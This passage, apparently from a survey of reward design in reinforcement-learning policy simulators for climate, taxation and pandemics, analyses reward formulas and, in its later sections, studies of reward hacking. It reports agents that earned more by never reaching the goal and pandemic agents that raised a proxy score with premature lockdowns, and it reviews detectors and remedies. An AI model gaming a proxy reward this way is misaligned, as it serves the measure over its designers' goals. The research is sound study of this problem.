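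Wolf acknowledges this problem, and other results in the thesis show how much it could matter. When Wolf kept the distance reward but also told the agents how fast each variable was changing, A2C's success rate rose from 0.12 to 0.32, while PPO's fell from 0.60 to 0.39 despite the extra information. Dueling double DQN has more settings than DQN, and its performance fell much more under the sparse reward. With settings chosen for that reward, the gap between the distance and sparse rewards might have been much smaller. The 2023 paper states that the researchers tuned the agents separately, but this may mean separately for each of the four algorithms, not for each of the three rewards.

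The success rate also favours rewards that are quick to learn from, because it counts failures from the beginning of training. All agents trained for 500,000 simulated years, and failed episodes are much shorter than successful ones. An agent that spent its first 100,000 years on failed episodes of 25 years each, and the remaining 400,000 on successful episodes of 400 years each, would have 4,000 failures and 1,000 successes. Its success rate would be 0.20, even though it never failed in the last four fifths of its training. The rates in the table therefore reflect how fast the agents learned more than how good they became.

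The sparse reward also depends on more than the end state. The agent receives −1 for breaking a limit, usually after a few decades, so it gets feedback long before it first reaches the goal. This could help it learn, but it also gives the agent a reason to settle for stagnation, because an episode that ends near the fossil end point without breaking a limit earns 0 rather than −1.

Discounting strengthens this incentive. Wolf used a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose a successful journey to the green end point takes 200 years, while a failed attempt breaks a limit in year 22. At the start, success is worth 0.13 and failure −0.80. An agent that could stagnate safely for a reward of 0 should attempt the journey only if the chance of success is above about 86%.

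A2C's results fit this explanation. It never reached the green end point with the sparse reward, but its average reward was about −0.5 late in training, so it must have broken a limit in only about half of its episodes. Wolf also observed that PPO and A2C tended to drift towards the fossil end point under this reward. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else would have made stagnation no better than failure, but it would have given the agents no information until their first success.

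The stated carbon limits are also inconsistent. The thesis gives both 345 and 945 billion tonnes, and the 2023 paper gives 600. The pre-industrial atmosphere held about 600 billion tonnes of carbon, so 945 is probably the 345 limit expressed as total carbon instead of excess carbon. The thesis's reference point of 0.59 also matches an excess of 345. The 600 in the 2023 paper is harder to explain. If the experiments had used it as the limit on excess carbon, the agents would have had much more room, and the fossil end point would have been within the limits.

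The distance and sparse rewards differ in timing, granularity and content. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the sparse reward and adding the distance as a shaping potential, which would leave the best policy unchanged. If the agents then succeeded as often as with the distance reward and avoided the needless growth limits, the problem would lie in using distance as an objective rather than in giving frequent feedback.

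### Several regions with the same reward

Rudd-Jones and colleagues extended AYS to several agents, each managing its own economy and renewable knowledge. The agents share one atmosphere, where carbon rises with their average emissions. Each agent learns with its own copy of PPO and treats the others as part of its environment. A run counts as a success if the world as a whole reaches the green end point.

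When all agents had the distance reward, they succeeded in about nine runs out of ten:

| Agents | Starting conditions | Simulated years of training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 120 million | 88% |
| 6 | Same for all | 300 million | 91% |
| 8 | Same for all | 300 million | 90% |
| 6 | Different | 600 million | 93% |
| 8 | Different | 600 million | 94% |

The larger groups also trained for longer, so their higher rates do not show that more agents make the problem easier. The researchers ran each of these longer experiments only twice.

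The later single agent succeeded in 88% of runs, which also helps to interpret Wolf's thesis. In the thesis, PPO's success rate was 0.60 with the same type of reward, but the agent trained for only 500,000 years, less than 1/200 as long. Wolf noticed that both DQN agents failed from the same starting points, those with high carbon and high output, and suspected that no agent could succeed from them. The later agent started from the same range of points, so if the two studies used the same limits, success is impossible from at most about one starting point in eight.

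The agents in these experiments were not told to cooperate, but the distance reward gave them a shared interest because each could earn a high reward only if carbon fell. The result is therefore less encouraging for climate negotiations, where governments have different aims.

### Regions with different rewards

The researchers then gave two agents different rewards. One kept the distance reward, while the other was rewarded only for its economic output above the limit. The success rate fell to 7%. When the second agent was instead rewarded for the amount of carbon in the air, the first could do nothing to prevent failure. In groups of three, two agents with the distance reward and one rewarded for output sometimes succeeded, but much less often than three agents with the distance reward.

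The agent rewarded for output consistently supported renewables, because less carbon means less damage to its economy. But it did not limit growth, and only supporting renewables is too slow. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025), the journal version of the study, also reports that an agent with this reward never reached the green end point when it was the only agent.

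The wrong goal in the reward does not seem to explain this result. By the estimate below, even a reward for output alone makes the green path the better choice for a single agent. On the model's scale from 0 to 1, the output reward is 0.14 a year at the start and 0.64 a year at the green end point, where output grows forever. If the agent does nothing and breaks the carbon limit after 22 years, which ends the episode, its return is about 3 at the study's discount factor of 0.99. If it instead earns nothing for 200 years and then 0.6 every year, its return is about 8.

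The agent therefore probably failed because it did not find the best path under its reward. Limiting growth reduces its reward immediately, and the benefit comes many decades later. Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that the reward must include both carbon and output for agents to reach the goal. In this model, including carbon may mainly help the agent learn. A different way of exploring might have worked as well, though the study did not test this.

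The conflict is more serious with two agents. Each benefits if it keeps its own economy growing while the other limits growth and reduces the carbon they share. Even an agent that accounts for the long-term benefit of lower carbon could leave the other to limit growth.

Agents with identical rewards can also come into conflict. In another experiment, both agents had the distance reward, but the researchers reduced the climate damage to one of them. This agent earned more than its neighbour, but the world reached the green end point less often. When it suffered only a quarter of the normal damage, it behaved much like an agent rewarded for output alone. The same reward formula can therefore produce very different behaviour in a region exposed to climate change and in one protected from it.

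### Agents that gained by never arriving

The distance reward can also encourage agents to delay success, because it is positive every year and success ends the episode. An agent near the green end point can earn up to 1.75 a year, but would stop receiving this reward once it arrived.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues saw this happen in some runs with a carbon-seeking opponent. The distance reward was meant to lead agents to the green end point, but in these runs they received more reward if they slowed the opponent down and never reached that point.

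The researchers solved this by adding the discounted value of future rewards when an episode ended early, so an agent no longer lost reward by arriving. For example, at a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1.75 a year forever is worth 175. Strnad and colleagues had already used a similar correction. When the world settled near one of the end points, they ended the episode and credited the agent with its latest reward for every remaining year.

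This correction is easy to calculate in AYS because the world hardly changes after it reaches an end point. In a larger simulator that stops in 2060, temperatures, debts and energy systems will usually still be changing, so the last reward may be a poor guide to the following decades.

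## Welfare and cost rewards in tax and climate simulators

Few policy simulators have a goal as clear as the green end point in AYS. Designers usually build the reward from economic quantities such as income, damage and cost. How they combine these quantities determines which public policies score well. A well-known example is the AI Economist, a learning agent that sets income taxes in a simulated economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *The AI Economist*, and Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested it more widely in a second paper with the same main title.

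### A planner that earns the change in welfare

The economy is a grid on which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each worker is also a learning agent that tries to raise its own utility, which increases with its coins and decreases with its labour. An episode has 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets. At the end, the simulator collects the taxes and divides the revenue equally among the workers.

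The planner's reward at each step is the change in a measure of social welfare, W:

rₜ = Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁

The planner's reward at each step is the change in social welfare. If welfare goes from 0 to 30, then to 50 and then to 45, the rewards are 30, 20 and −5. They add up to 45, the final welfare, because the intermediate values cancel out, as they do in potential-based shaping. The 2020 paper points out that, without discounting, the planner's objective is social welfare at the end of the episode. The planner therefore receives an end-state reward in parts over the episode. In shaping, the final potential must be zero, but here the final value stays because it is the objective.

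However, the per-step rewards add up to the final score only without discounting, and the 2021 experiments used a discount factor of 0.998. A gain in the last step therefore counted for only 0.135 of its full value. Suppose one tax plan raises welfare by 80 at the end of the first year and has no further effect, while another raises it by 100 at the end of the tenth. The second plan is better without discounting, but discounting reduces its value to 14 and the first plan's to 65. If we rewrite the discounted sum in terms of welfare levels, only about 14% of the weight falls on final welfare and the rest falls on welfare at earlier steps.

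### Two definitions of welfare

Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two measures of welfare. One multiplies equality by productivity, which is the total number of coins. Equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount.

Suppose four workers own 100, 200, 300 and 400 coins. Their equality is 0.67, and the product of equality and total coins is 667. If a tax changes their holdings to 150, 200, 250 and 300, the total falls by 10%, but equality rises to 0.81 and the product to 733, so the planner prefers the tax.

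The other measure is a weighted average of the workers' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to their coins. The table compares the two measures for the four workers before the tax.

| Worker's coins | What one extra coin adds to equality × productivity | Weight of the worker's utility in the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 1.33 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
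| 400 | 0 | 0.12 |

The second column follows from the definition of equality. An extra coin for the richest worker raises productivity but lowers equality by just enough to leave the product of the two unchanged, however many workers there are. The richest worker's income therefore increases the reward only if it reaches the other workers through taxes or trade.

The measures also differ in that only utility subtracts labour. A tax that makes everyone work much harder for slightly more money therefore raises the product but may leave every worker worse off.

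### How the objective changed the taxes

The researchers compared the planner with three other tax systems:

- **Free market:** no taxes at all.
- **US federal:** rates from the 2018 income tax, which rise from 10% to 37%.
- **Saez:** a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates the best rates for a simple one-step economy from the distribution of incomes and how strongly they respond to taxes.

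In a one-step economy with 100 workers, the planner learned almost the same rates as the Saez formula, which suggests that the method works where economists know the answer. In the larger economy, the planner did better than the formula on both measures:

| Workers | Gain over Saez in equality × productivity | Gain over Saez in income-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

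The 2020 version reported a 16% gain in equality times productivity with four workers. Compared with the free market, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower. In the 2021 version, the Saez formula was a stronger baseline because the researchers tried many estimates of how incomes respond to taxes and used the one that worked best. But the formula maximises a form of income-weighted utility, so the planner's larger lead on equality times productivity may be partly because only the planner was trained to maximise that product.

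The choice of measure also affected which existing tax system scored higher. Income-weighted utility was always higher with the Saez formula than with the US rates, but equality times productivity was often higher with the US rates, especially with ten workers.

With four workers, the planner set similar taxes for both objectives. Rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest just below and above that range. With ten workers, the schedules differed, and taxes were lower overall when the objective was equality times productivity, possibly because this objective ignores the burden of work and so gives the planner more to gain from encouraging work. Zheng and colleagues write that they can't explain the schedules intuitively, which would make it hard for a government to defend them.

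The 2020 paper also tested a learned tax schedule on human participants who earned real money. The planner had been trained to maximize equality times productivity, but with people its schedule only roughly matched the Saez formula on that measure. It did better than the formula on income-weighted utility.

### Did the planner need a reward at every step?

The planner observed the workers' coins and the state of the market, so it could in principle adjust taxes to events. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) replaced all its observations with a fixed list of ones, and the planner's performance did not change. A constant set of tax rates therefore seems to be enough in this economy.

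If so, the planner only needs to find one good set of rates, which is much easier than planning over 1,000 steps, and a single score per episode is enough to compare two sets. Gasztowtt and colleagues also tested the AI Economist's method in three other simulations against bandits, simple algorithms that pick an option, receive its total payoff and pick again. One bandit matched or beat the AI Economist in two of the three. The AI Economist's success is therefore weak evidence that a planner needs a dense reward.

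### Four penalties in one carbon-price reward

GCAM-Gym combines four penalties instead of measuring welfare. Let T be the temperature, C carbon tax revenue as a share of output, G the inequality index for emissions per person and P the rise in the electricity price since the last period. The reward is then

r = −[0.40 × (T − 1.5)² + 0.30 × 10C + 0.15 × G + 0.15 × 5(P − 0.05)]

where the terms in T and P count as zero if the temperature is below 1.5°C or the price rises by less than 5%.

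The four weights add up to 1, but they don't measure the relative importance of the penalties, because the penalties have different units and Zhang and colleagues also multiply one of them by 10 and another by 5. The trade-offs are easier to see from examples.

In the climate simulator, cooling the world from 2.0°C to 1.9°C for one period improves the reward by 0.036, as much as lowering carbon tax revenue by 1.2% of output. Cooling it from 1.6°C to 1.5°C improves the reward by only 0.004, and cooling below 1.5°C doesn't improve it at all.

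A price of 100 per tonne on 40 billion tonnes of emissions raises 4 trillion in revenue, while a price of 300 on 10 billion tonnes raises 3 trillion. The second price therefore has the lower cost penalty, although it cuts emissions much further and probably costs the economy more.

If four of the five regions stop emitting and the fifth still emits a little, the inequality index reaches its maximum of 0.8 and the fairness penalty reaches its maximum of 0.12. The agent can therefore lose reward when the world has almost eliminated emissions. It could also reduce the penalty by raising emissions in the regions that emit least per person.

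The stability penalty applies when the electricity price rises by 15% in a single period, but not when it rises by 5% in each of seven periods, which leaves it 41% higher.

### When the best score misses the target

The climate penalty starts at 1.5°C in every period. The reward does not change sharply at 2°C, the limit Zhang and colleagues use in a separate test for 2060. Lowering the final temperature from 2.01°C to 1.99°C means the path passes that test, but improves its last reward by only 0.008.

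The best-scoring path can therefore differ from the cheapest path that meets the target. Suppose two paths differ only in the last period. One ends at 1.99°C with tax revenue of 0.5% of output, and the other ends at 1.80°C with revenue of 1.5%. Both meet the target, and the first is cheaper, but the second scores better because its climate and cost penalties total 0.081, compared with 0.111 for the first.

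The researchers compared seven methods, running each ten times. The returns and costs below are averages of the middle half of the runs. The last column shows the average yearly tax revenue on the cheapest path that met the target, for methods that met it in every run.

| Method | Simulations per run | Best return | Runs that met 2°C | Lowest cost, % of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, an optimiser that refines its better proposals | 24 | −0.708 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
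| Bayesian optimisation, starting from a language model's proposals | 24 | −0.847 | 10 of 10 | 1.2 |
| PPO, trained on the simplified stand-in | 5 | −0.850 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Bayesian optimisation | 24 | −0.900 | 10 of 10 | 1.3 |
| Random search | 24 | −0.918 | 8 of 10 | – |
| Language model that sets one price at a time | 3 | −1.045 | 6 of 10 | – |
| Fixed price schedules | 3 | −1.229 | 0 of 10 | – |

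Bayesian optimisation uses past results to predict which untried paths might score well. CMA-ES had both the best return and the lowest cost, but the two rankings differ further down the table. PPO, which never charged for carbon, ranks third by return but never met the 2°C target, while random search met it in eight runs and ranks fifth. A designer who needs paths to meet the target should therefore add that condition to the reward or discard the paths that fail it.

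Most of these methods choose all seven prices before the simulation starts and learn only from the total return, so dividing the return into seven rewards does not help them. When Zhang and colleagues delayed each observation and reward by one period, the typical result of CMA-ES, random search and ordinary Bayesian optimisation did not change. The language model that chose one price at a time did slightly worse in a typical run, but it met the target in eight runs instead of six. PPO had finished training before these tests. The benchmark therefore can't yet show whether rewards at every step help an agent learn to set carbon prices.

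### What the temperature faults did to the results

Some of the temperatures used in these rewards were wrong. When the researchers switched off a faulty routine, the final temperature in one path rose from −0.66°C to 1.96°C, and carbon dioxide rose from 114 parts per million, less than half the pre-industrial level, to 468.

The path met the 2°C target either way, but the false reading removed a climate penalty that should have been 0.086 in the last period. An optimiser that receives such a reward may propose more paths that trigger the same fault. Recalculating the scores would not undo this, because the early scores influenced which paths the optimiser tried later. The researchers conclude that a valid comparison needs new runs with repaired software.

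Smaller errors matter too. Removing the routine made the path with no carbon price end 0.035°C warmer. The corrected path above met the target by only 0.036°C, so an error of that size is almost enough to turn a pass into a failure. One fixed schedule of rising carbon prices ended at 2.42°C, hotter than the 2.26°C with no carbon price. Cutting coal use removes pollution that cools the planet, which might explain part of the difference, but the faults might also explain it.

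### Countries that pay for their own efforts

A simulator with several countries needs a separate reward for each. RICE-N, a simulator of climate negotiations, rewards each region for its own utility from consumption. Climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions both reduce consumption, so the designer doesn't have to weight them separately. The designer still has to decide how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A region gets no reward for damage it prevents elsewhere.

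In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025) define each country's reward as the negative of three costs: climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and spending on protection from climate damage. Each year from 2016 to 2050, every country chooses how hard to work on clean energy, methane and land use, and how much to spend on protection.

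Damage grows with the fourth power of warming, so it more than triples when warming rises from 1.5°C to 2°C. The cost of cutting emissions grows with the square of the effort, so half the effort costs a quarter as much. Steady, shared effort therefore costs less than a few large efforts.

The study mainly aimed to speed up training. Its climate model, CICERO-SCM, takes about 0.4 seconds to simulate a year, which is too slow when training can require millions of simulated years. Lassen and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the model, which made training over 100 times faster. In a simple test with four identical countries, the agents learned the same behaviour with the network as with the original model, but the researchers had made clean energy almost free. In a second test with ten different countries, they set the cost of the same warming 1,000 times higher for one country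 than for another. These invented numbers are suitable for testing the software but provide little evidence about which climate measures real countries should take.

### Fifteen more years of damage

To give countries a reason to cut emissions in the late 2040s, Lassen and colleagues run the climate model for another 15 years after the episode ends and subtract the damage in those years from the last reward:

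final reward = reward for 2050 − damage from 2051 to 2065

The calculation assumes that each country's emissions start at their 2050 level and grow at the rates of a standard scenario, and that protection fades by 5% a year. A country that has cut its emissions therefore keeps the benefit, but no country can make further cuts. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues build on this method for the 15-year projection in their study of negotiations.

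Unlike potential-based shaping, this correction changes the objective on purpose. It reduces the end-date problem but doesn't remove it. An effort in 2016 can earn credit for almost 50 years of lower damage, while an effort in 2050 earns credit for about 15. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so most of the later benefit still doesn't count.

The length of the extension is a strong assumption. The correction used in AYS treats the last reward as if it continued forever. At the Danish studies' discount factor of 0.999, this would give the final year's damage about 1,000 times its normal weight, so the state of the world in 2050 would dominate the return. The 15-year extension gives that damage about 15 times its normal weight, which leaves most of the weight on earlier years. Lassen and colleagues describe their extension as a practical measure, not a general solution to long horizons.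 Neither Danish study trained agents without the extension, so we don't know how much it changed their behaviour.

### Penalties for broken promises

Even with this correction, each country has an incentive to rely on the others' efforts. In a calculation by Moll-Elsborg and colleagues, four identical countries make the same effort. If one reduces its effort, its own return improves from −21.78 to −21.69, but the combined return of all four falls from −87.12 to −87.32.

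The researchers then let the countries negotiate. Each year, they could propose methane commitments, accept or reject them, and decide what to do. In some experiments, a country paid a penalty if it did less than it had promised. The table shows the range over three runs, and a commitment of 1 means full effort. The combined return excludes the penalties, so it measures only climate damage and the cost of the countries' efforts.

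| Penalty | Combined return | Peak warming, °C | Broken commitments | Highest average commitment of any country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54–1.56 | – | – |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47–1.48 | 5–15 of 69 | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 | None | 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47–1.48 | None | 0.32 |

Without a penalty, agreements didn't stop countries from relying on each other, and the result was worse than if all had made the same fixed effort. A low penalty improved the combined return, although countries still broke some of their promises. A medium penalty stopped countries from breaking them and kept almost all of the gain.

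With a high penalty, countries kept their promises but promised much less, and the combined return fell. Peak warming stayed about the same, so the loss may have come from a more expensive division of mitigation among countries. A country that falls slightly short also receives the same penalty as one that does nothing, which makes ambitious promises risky. A penalty that grew with the shortfall might have discouraged such promises less, but the study did not test one.

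The researchers could see the problem with the high penalty they had added to the reward because they measured climate costs separately. A designer who looked only at broken promises would have considered the penalty a success.

### Keeping the objectives separate

All of these rewards combine several goals into one number before training starts. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies Using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called JUSTICE that keeps the goals separate. It looks for Pareto-optimal policies, those for which no other policy it finds does better on one goal without doing worse on another.

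Rawat explains that JUSTICE has two rewards, one for temperature and one for net economic output. The researchers trained it 100 times with different weights on these rewards. Each training run still maximises a single weighted sum, but people don't have to agree on the weights in advance.

The experiments produced 22 policies, and Biswas and colleagues examined three in detail: one that favours the climate, one that favours the economy and a compromise. For the first, they chose a policy with slightly more warming than the lowest-temperature policy but much higher output. They could see this trade-off only because they had the whole set. The compromise was slightly better on both goals than the single solution from RICE50+, a conventional climate-economy model.

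Weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 on climate and 0 on output, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. The third does better than each of the others on one goal, so it belongs in the set of Pareto-optimal policies. But whatever the weights, one of the other two has a weighted average of at least 5, while the third always has 4, so a designer who tries every weighting will never find it. Designers can find such policies with other search methods, or by setting a minimum for one goal and maximising the other.

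JUSTICE lets people choose between climate and output after training, once they can see the trade-offs. Designers still make other value choices beforehand. Measuring output as a global total gives a dollar in a rich region the same weight as a dollar in a poor one. The designers also decide how far into the future results count and whether to reward the temperature every year or only at the end.

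Fairness between regions is another such choice. According to Rawat, the researchers calculated an inequality index for the finished policies but did not reward the agents for improving it. The 22 policies therefore show how fair different trade-offs between climate and output turned out to be, but they might not include a much fairer policy with slightly lower output.

Designers could make fairness one of the goals. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) develops a method that learns a set of fair policies for people with different preferences, whereas earlier methods learned one policy for fixed preferences. The method defines fairness with a welfare function, so designers would have to choose that function, as Zheng and colleagues chose between equality times productivity and income-weighted utility.

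## Experiments with deliberately faulty rewards in pandemic policy

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that fail to serve the designers' goals or work against them. The agents in the AYS model that earned more by never reaching the green end point are an unintended example. To provoke reward hacking, other researchers deliberately leave something out of a reward, then train an agent on it and measure the damage, often in a simulated epidemic.

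### A town with ten hospital beds

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) introduced PandemicSimulator. Its standard version models a town of 1,000 people who live in households and visit workplaces, schools, shops and hair salons. Every hour, the simulator randomly selects contacts between people in each place, and infected people may pass on the virus. The hospital has room for ten critically ill patients.

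The agent acts as the government. Each day it can raise or lower the restrictions by one stage, or leave them unchanged. It can't observe who is infected, only test results and hospital numbers. A training episode lasts 120 days.

| Stage | Cut in contacts | Largest gathering | Closed | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No limit | Nothing | 0 |
| 1 | None | 50 | Nothing | 0.013 |
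| 2 | 30% | 25 | Schools, hair salons | 0.035 |
| 3 | 50% | None allowed | Schools, hair salons | 0.065 |
| 4 | 70% | None allowed | Also offices and retail stores | 0.100 |

The last column follows from the reward. If c is the number of people in critical condition and s is the stage, the reward for a day is

r = −0.4 × max((c − 10)/10, 0) − 0.1 × (s/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |change in s|

Each critical patient beyond the tenth lowers the reward by 0.04 a day, so a day of full lockdown lowers it as much as two and a half patients without a bed. The first ten critical patients carry no penalty, and the formula leaves out deaths. Kompella and colleagues call the last term a shaping reward, but it doesn't cancel out as a potential-based one would. Raising restrictions by a stage and lowering them again reduces the reward by 0.04, which makes steady restrictions part of the objective.

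The trained agent beat the best hand-written plan on every measure Kompella and colleagues compared, and its learned policy also worked in a town of 10,000. They warn that their scale for the cost of each stage is arbitrary and that policymakers would need to enter real economic costs.

### Training on one score and grading on another

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used this simulator and three others to study faulty rewards systematically. For each task, they trained the agent only on a proxy reward, then graded it on a second formula they called the true reward. In one pandemic task, the proxy covered public health and the economy, while the true reward also included the political cost of restrictions.

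They distinguished three kinds of fault, which are easiest to explain with their traffic simulator, where the agent controls some of the cars. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but weights them wrongly, for example by penalizing hard acceleration too little. An ontological fault replaces the intended quantity with another that seems to express the same idea, such as using average speed instead of commuting time. A fault of scope measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as speed only near a junction.

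They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. Depending on the task, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true score fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighted | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighted | Yes, suddenly |
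| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Health penalty too small | Misweighted | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighted | No |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
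| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

The true score fell in one of the four tasks with misweighted rewards and in three of the four with an ontological fault. Nine tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that designers should worry more about measuring the wrong thing than about getting a weight slightly wrong.

In the pandemic task without a political cost, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This raised the proxy score by keeping both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true score fell because the town was under strict rules while few people were visibly ill, which Pan and colleagues argue could cause public unrest. Increasing random testing gave the agent better information but left the proxy score about the same and slightly lowered the true score.

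Longer training and finer control could also lower the true score. In the video game, the true score rose with the proxy at first and then declined as training continued, although larger networks had caused no problem with the same kind of proxy. In the traffic simulator, agents that could set their acceleration more precisely earned about the same proxy score but a lower true score. All these agents were small, and the pandemic agent that the researchers treated as trustworthy had two layers of 16 units.

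A proxy that tracks the true score in ordinary conditions can still fail. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two scores in most of the tasks with reward hacking, both early in training and at the end.

### Warning signs

Because a sudden fall is hard to predict from the results of smaller agents, Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare an agent's choices with those of a trusted agent in the same situations. Given one acceptable and one harmful pandemic agent, a detector based on the average difference gave the harmful one the higher alarm score only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A detector based on the range of differences did so 88% of the time. On the traffic task with a scope fault, however, the range detector was right only 57% of the time and the average detector 75%, so a designer with a new simulator would not know which to trust.

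*SimHack* (2026) uses a model fitted to earlier training runs to predict, before training starts, when reward hacking will become dominant under a new training set-up. Its forecasts ranked new set-ups well by how soon hacking became dominant. However, they depend on earlier runs in which someone could recognize hacking, and recognizing it may be the hardest part for a public policy.

### Staying close to a reference policy

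Pan and colleagues' results raise the problem of how to define reward hacking. If an agent trains on an unrelated reward and does badly, few people would call that hacking, because the reward was never a sensible stand-in for the goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) solve this in *Correlated Proxies* with a reference policy, which is an existing rule for choosing actions. In the pandemic task, this policy imitates plans that governments used during the pandemic and some hand-written ones.

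Under their definition, a reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on that proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. The definition allows the two rewards to disagree completely in situations that the reference policy never reaches, and a capable agent may learn to reach those situations.

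The researchers' remedy is to penalize the agent for spending its time in different situations from the reference policy. The agent maximizes

proxy return − λ√χ²

where χ² measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's. To calculate it, square the agent's share of time in each situation, divide by the reference policy's share, add up the results and subtract 1. Suppose the reference policy has strict rules and few infections on 10% of days, and the agent raises this to 20%. Then √χ² is 0.33. If the reference policy has such days only 1% of the time and the agent raises this to 11%, √χ² is 1.0, so the same increase costs three times as much in rarer circumstances.

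The weight λ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two rewards. At r = 0.6 the second factor is 0.8, and it shrinks to zero as the proxy becomes perfect. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true score improves by at least

(proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

with improvements measured in standard deviations. At r = 0.8 and √χ² = 0.5, a proxy improvement of 0.4 guarantees a true improvement of 0.125, but a proxy improvement of 0.2 guarantees nothing.

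Nobody can list every situation in a large simulator, so the method estimates the penalty during training:

1. Run the agent and the reference policy for a number of episodes.
2. Train a second neural network to tell which of the two produced each situation and action. Its answers reveal how much more often the agent gets there.
3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward wherever the agent goes much more often than the reference policy.
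4. Update the agent with PPO and start again.

The table shows the median true score in the pandemic task over five runs. KL divergence, another measure of difference, penalizes rare situations less heavily than χ².

| What the agent trained on | True score |
|---|---|
| True reward | −2.65 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty on situations | −10.24 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on situations | −10.68 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty on choices of action | −12.20 |
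| Nothing (the reference policy itself) | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −29.57 |

Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than it would have by copying the governments' plans. The best penalty prevented this, but closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. Penalizing unusual actions instead of unusual situations hardly helped, because small changes in daily decisions can add up to a very different epidemic.

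These scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true score, which a designer without the true formula could not do. Penalizing unfamiliar situations also discourages the untried strategies that reinforcement learning is meant to find.

The correlation r is also unknown in practice. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained the agent against the least favourable reward that still has an assumed correlation with the proxy. They graded the pandemic agents on 1,000 randomly weighted rewards. Over a wide range of correlations, their main method had a higher average score than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and varied less. A second version assumes that designers have listed every relevant quantity and are unsure only about the weights. It did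 worse when the grading included quantities missing from its training, and the flaw in the pandemic proxy is that it omits a relevant quantity.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Designers usually repair a faulty reward by hand: they train an agent, watch what it does and edit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this process. Their method keeps the proxy and learns a correction to add to it:

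1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Run the agent and a reference policy, then ask which of two complete episodes is better, one from each.
3. Train a neural network to produce a correction for every step, so that the corrected rewards agree with the answers.
4. Train a new agent on the corrected reward and repeat.

Many corrections could fit the same answers, so the method adds two preferences. If the proxy already ranked a pair of episodes correctly, the correction for both should stay close to zero. If the proxy ranked them wrongly, the correction should lower the rewards in the worse episode and leave those in the better episode unchanged. Otherwise the agent might learn to imitate the reference policy's mediocre decisions. These preferences weaken as the repair proceeds.

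In the pandemic task, agents trained on the repaired reward outperformed the reference policy. After two rounds of repair, they also did substantially better than agents trained with rival methods, including one that learned a whole reward from comparisons and one that used Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The repair worked about as well with a random reference policy as with one that imitated government plans. New agents trained on the finished reward for longer than during the repair achieved even better true scores. In the insulin task, however, much longer training eventually made the true score worse, so a repaired reward can still contain faults that agents exploit only after more training.

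Each answer is a yes-or-no judgment on a whole episode, much like an end-state reward, and the method turns many of these judgments into a dense reward. A program, rather than people, compared the episodes using the true formula, and it was less likely to err when the scores were further apart. When they differed by 2 points, it was right 88% of the time. Each round of the pandemic task compared each of 79 episodes from one side with each of 79 from the other, for a total of 6,241 comparisons. At a minute each, these would take a person 104 hours.

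The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a missing reward term when the judge applies that term consistently. Real people might disagree about whether a town with fewer deaths but more protests did better, and they would have to compare two 192-day epidemics. The researchers tested noisier answers only in a small grid world, where doubling the noise setting made the results worse.

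### Which formula is the true one?

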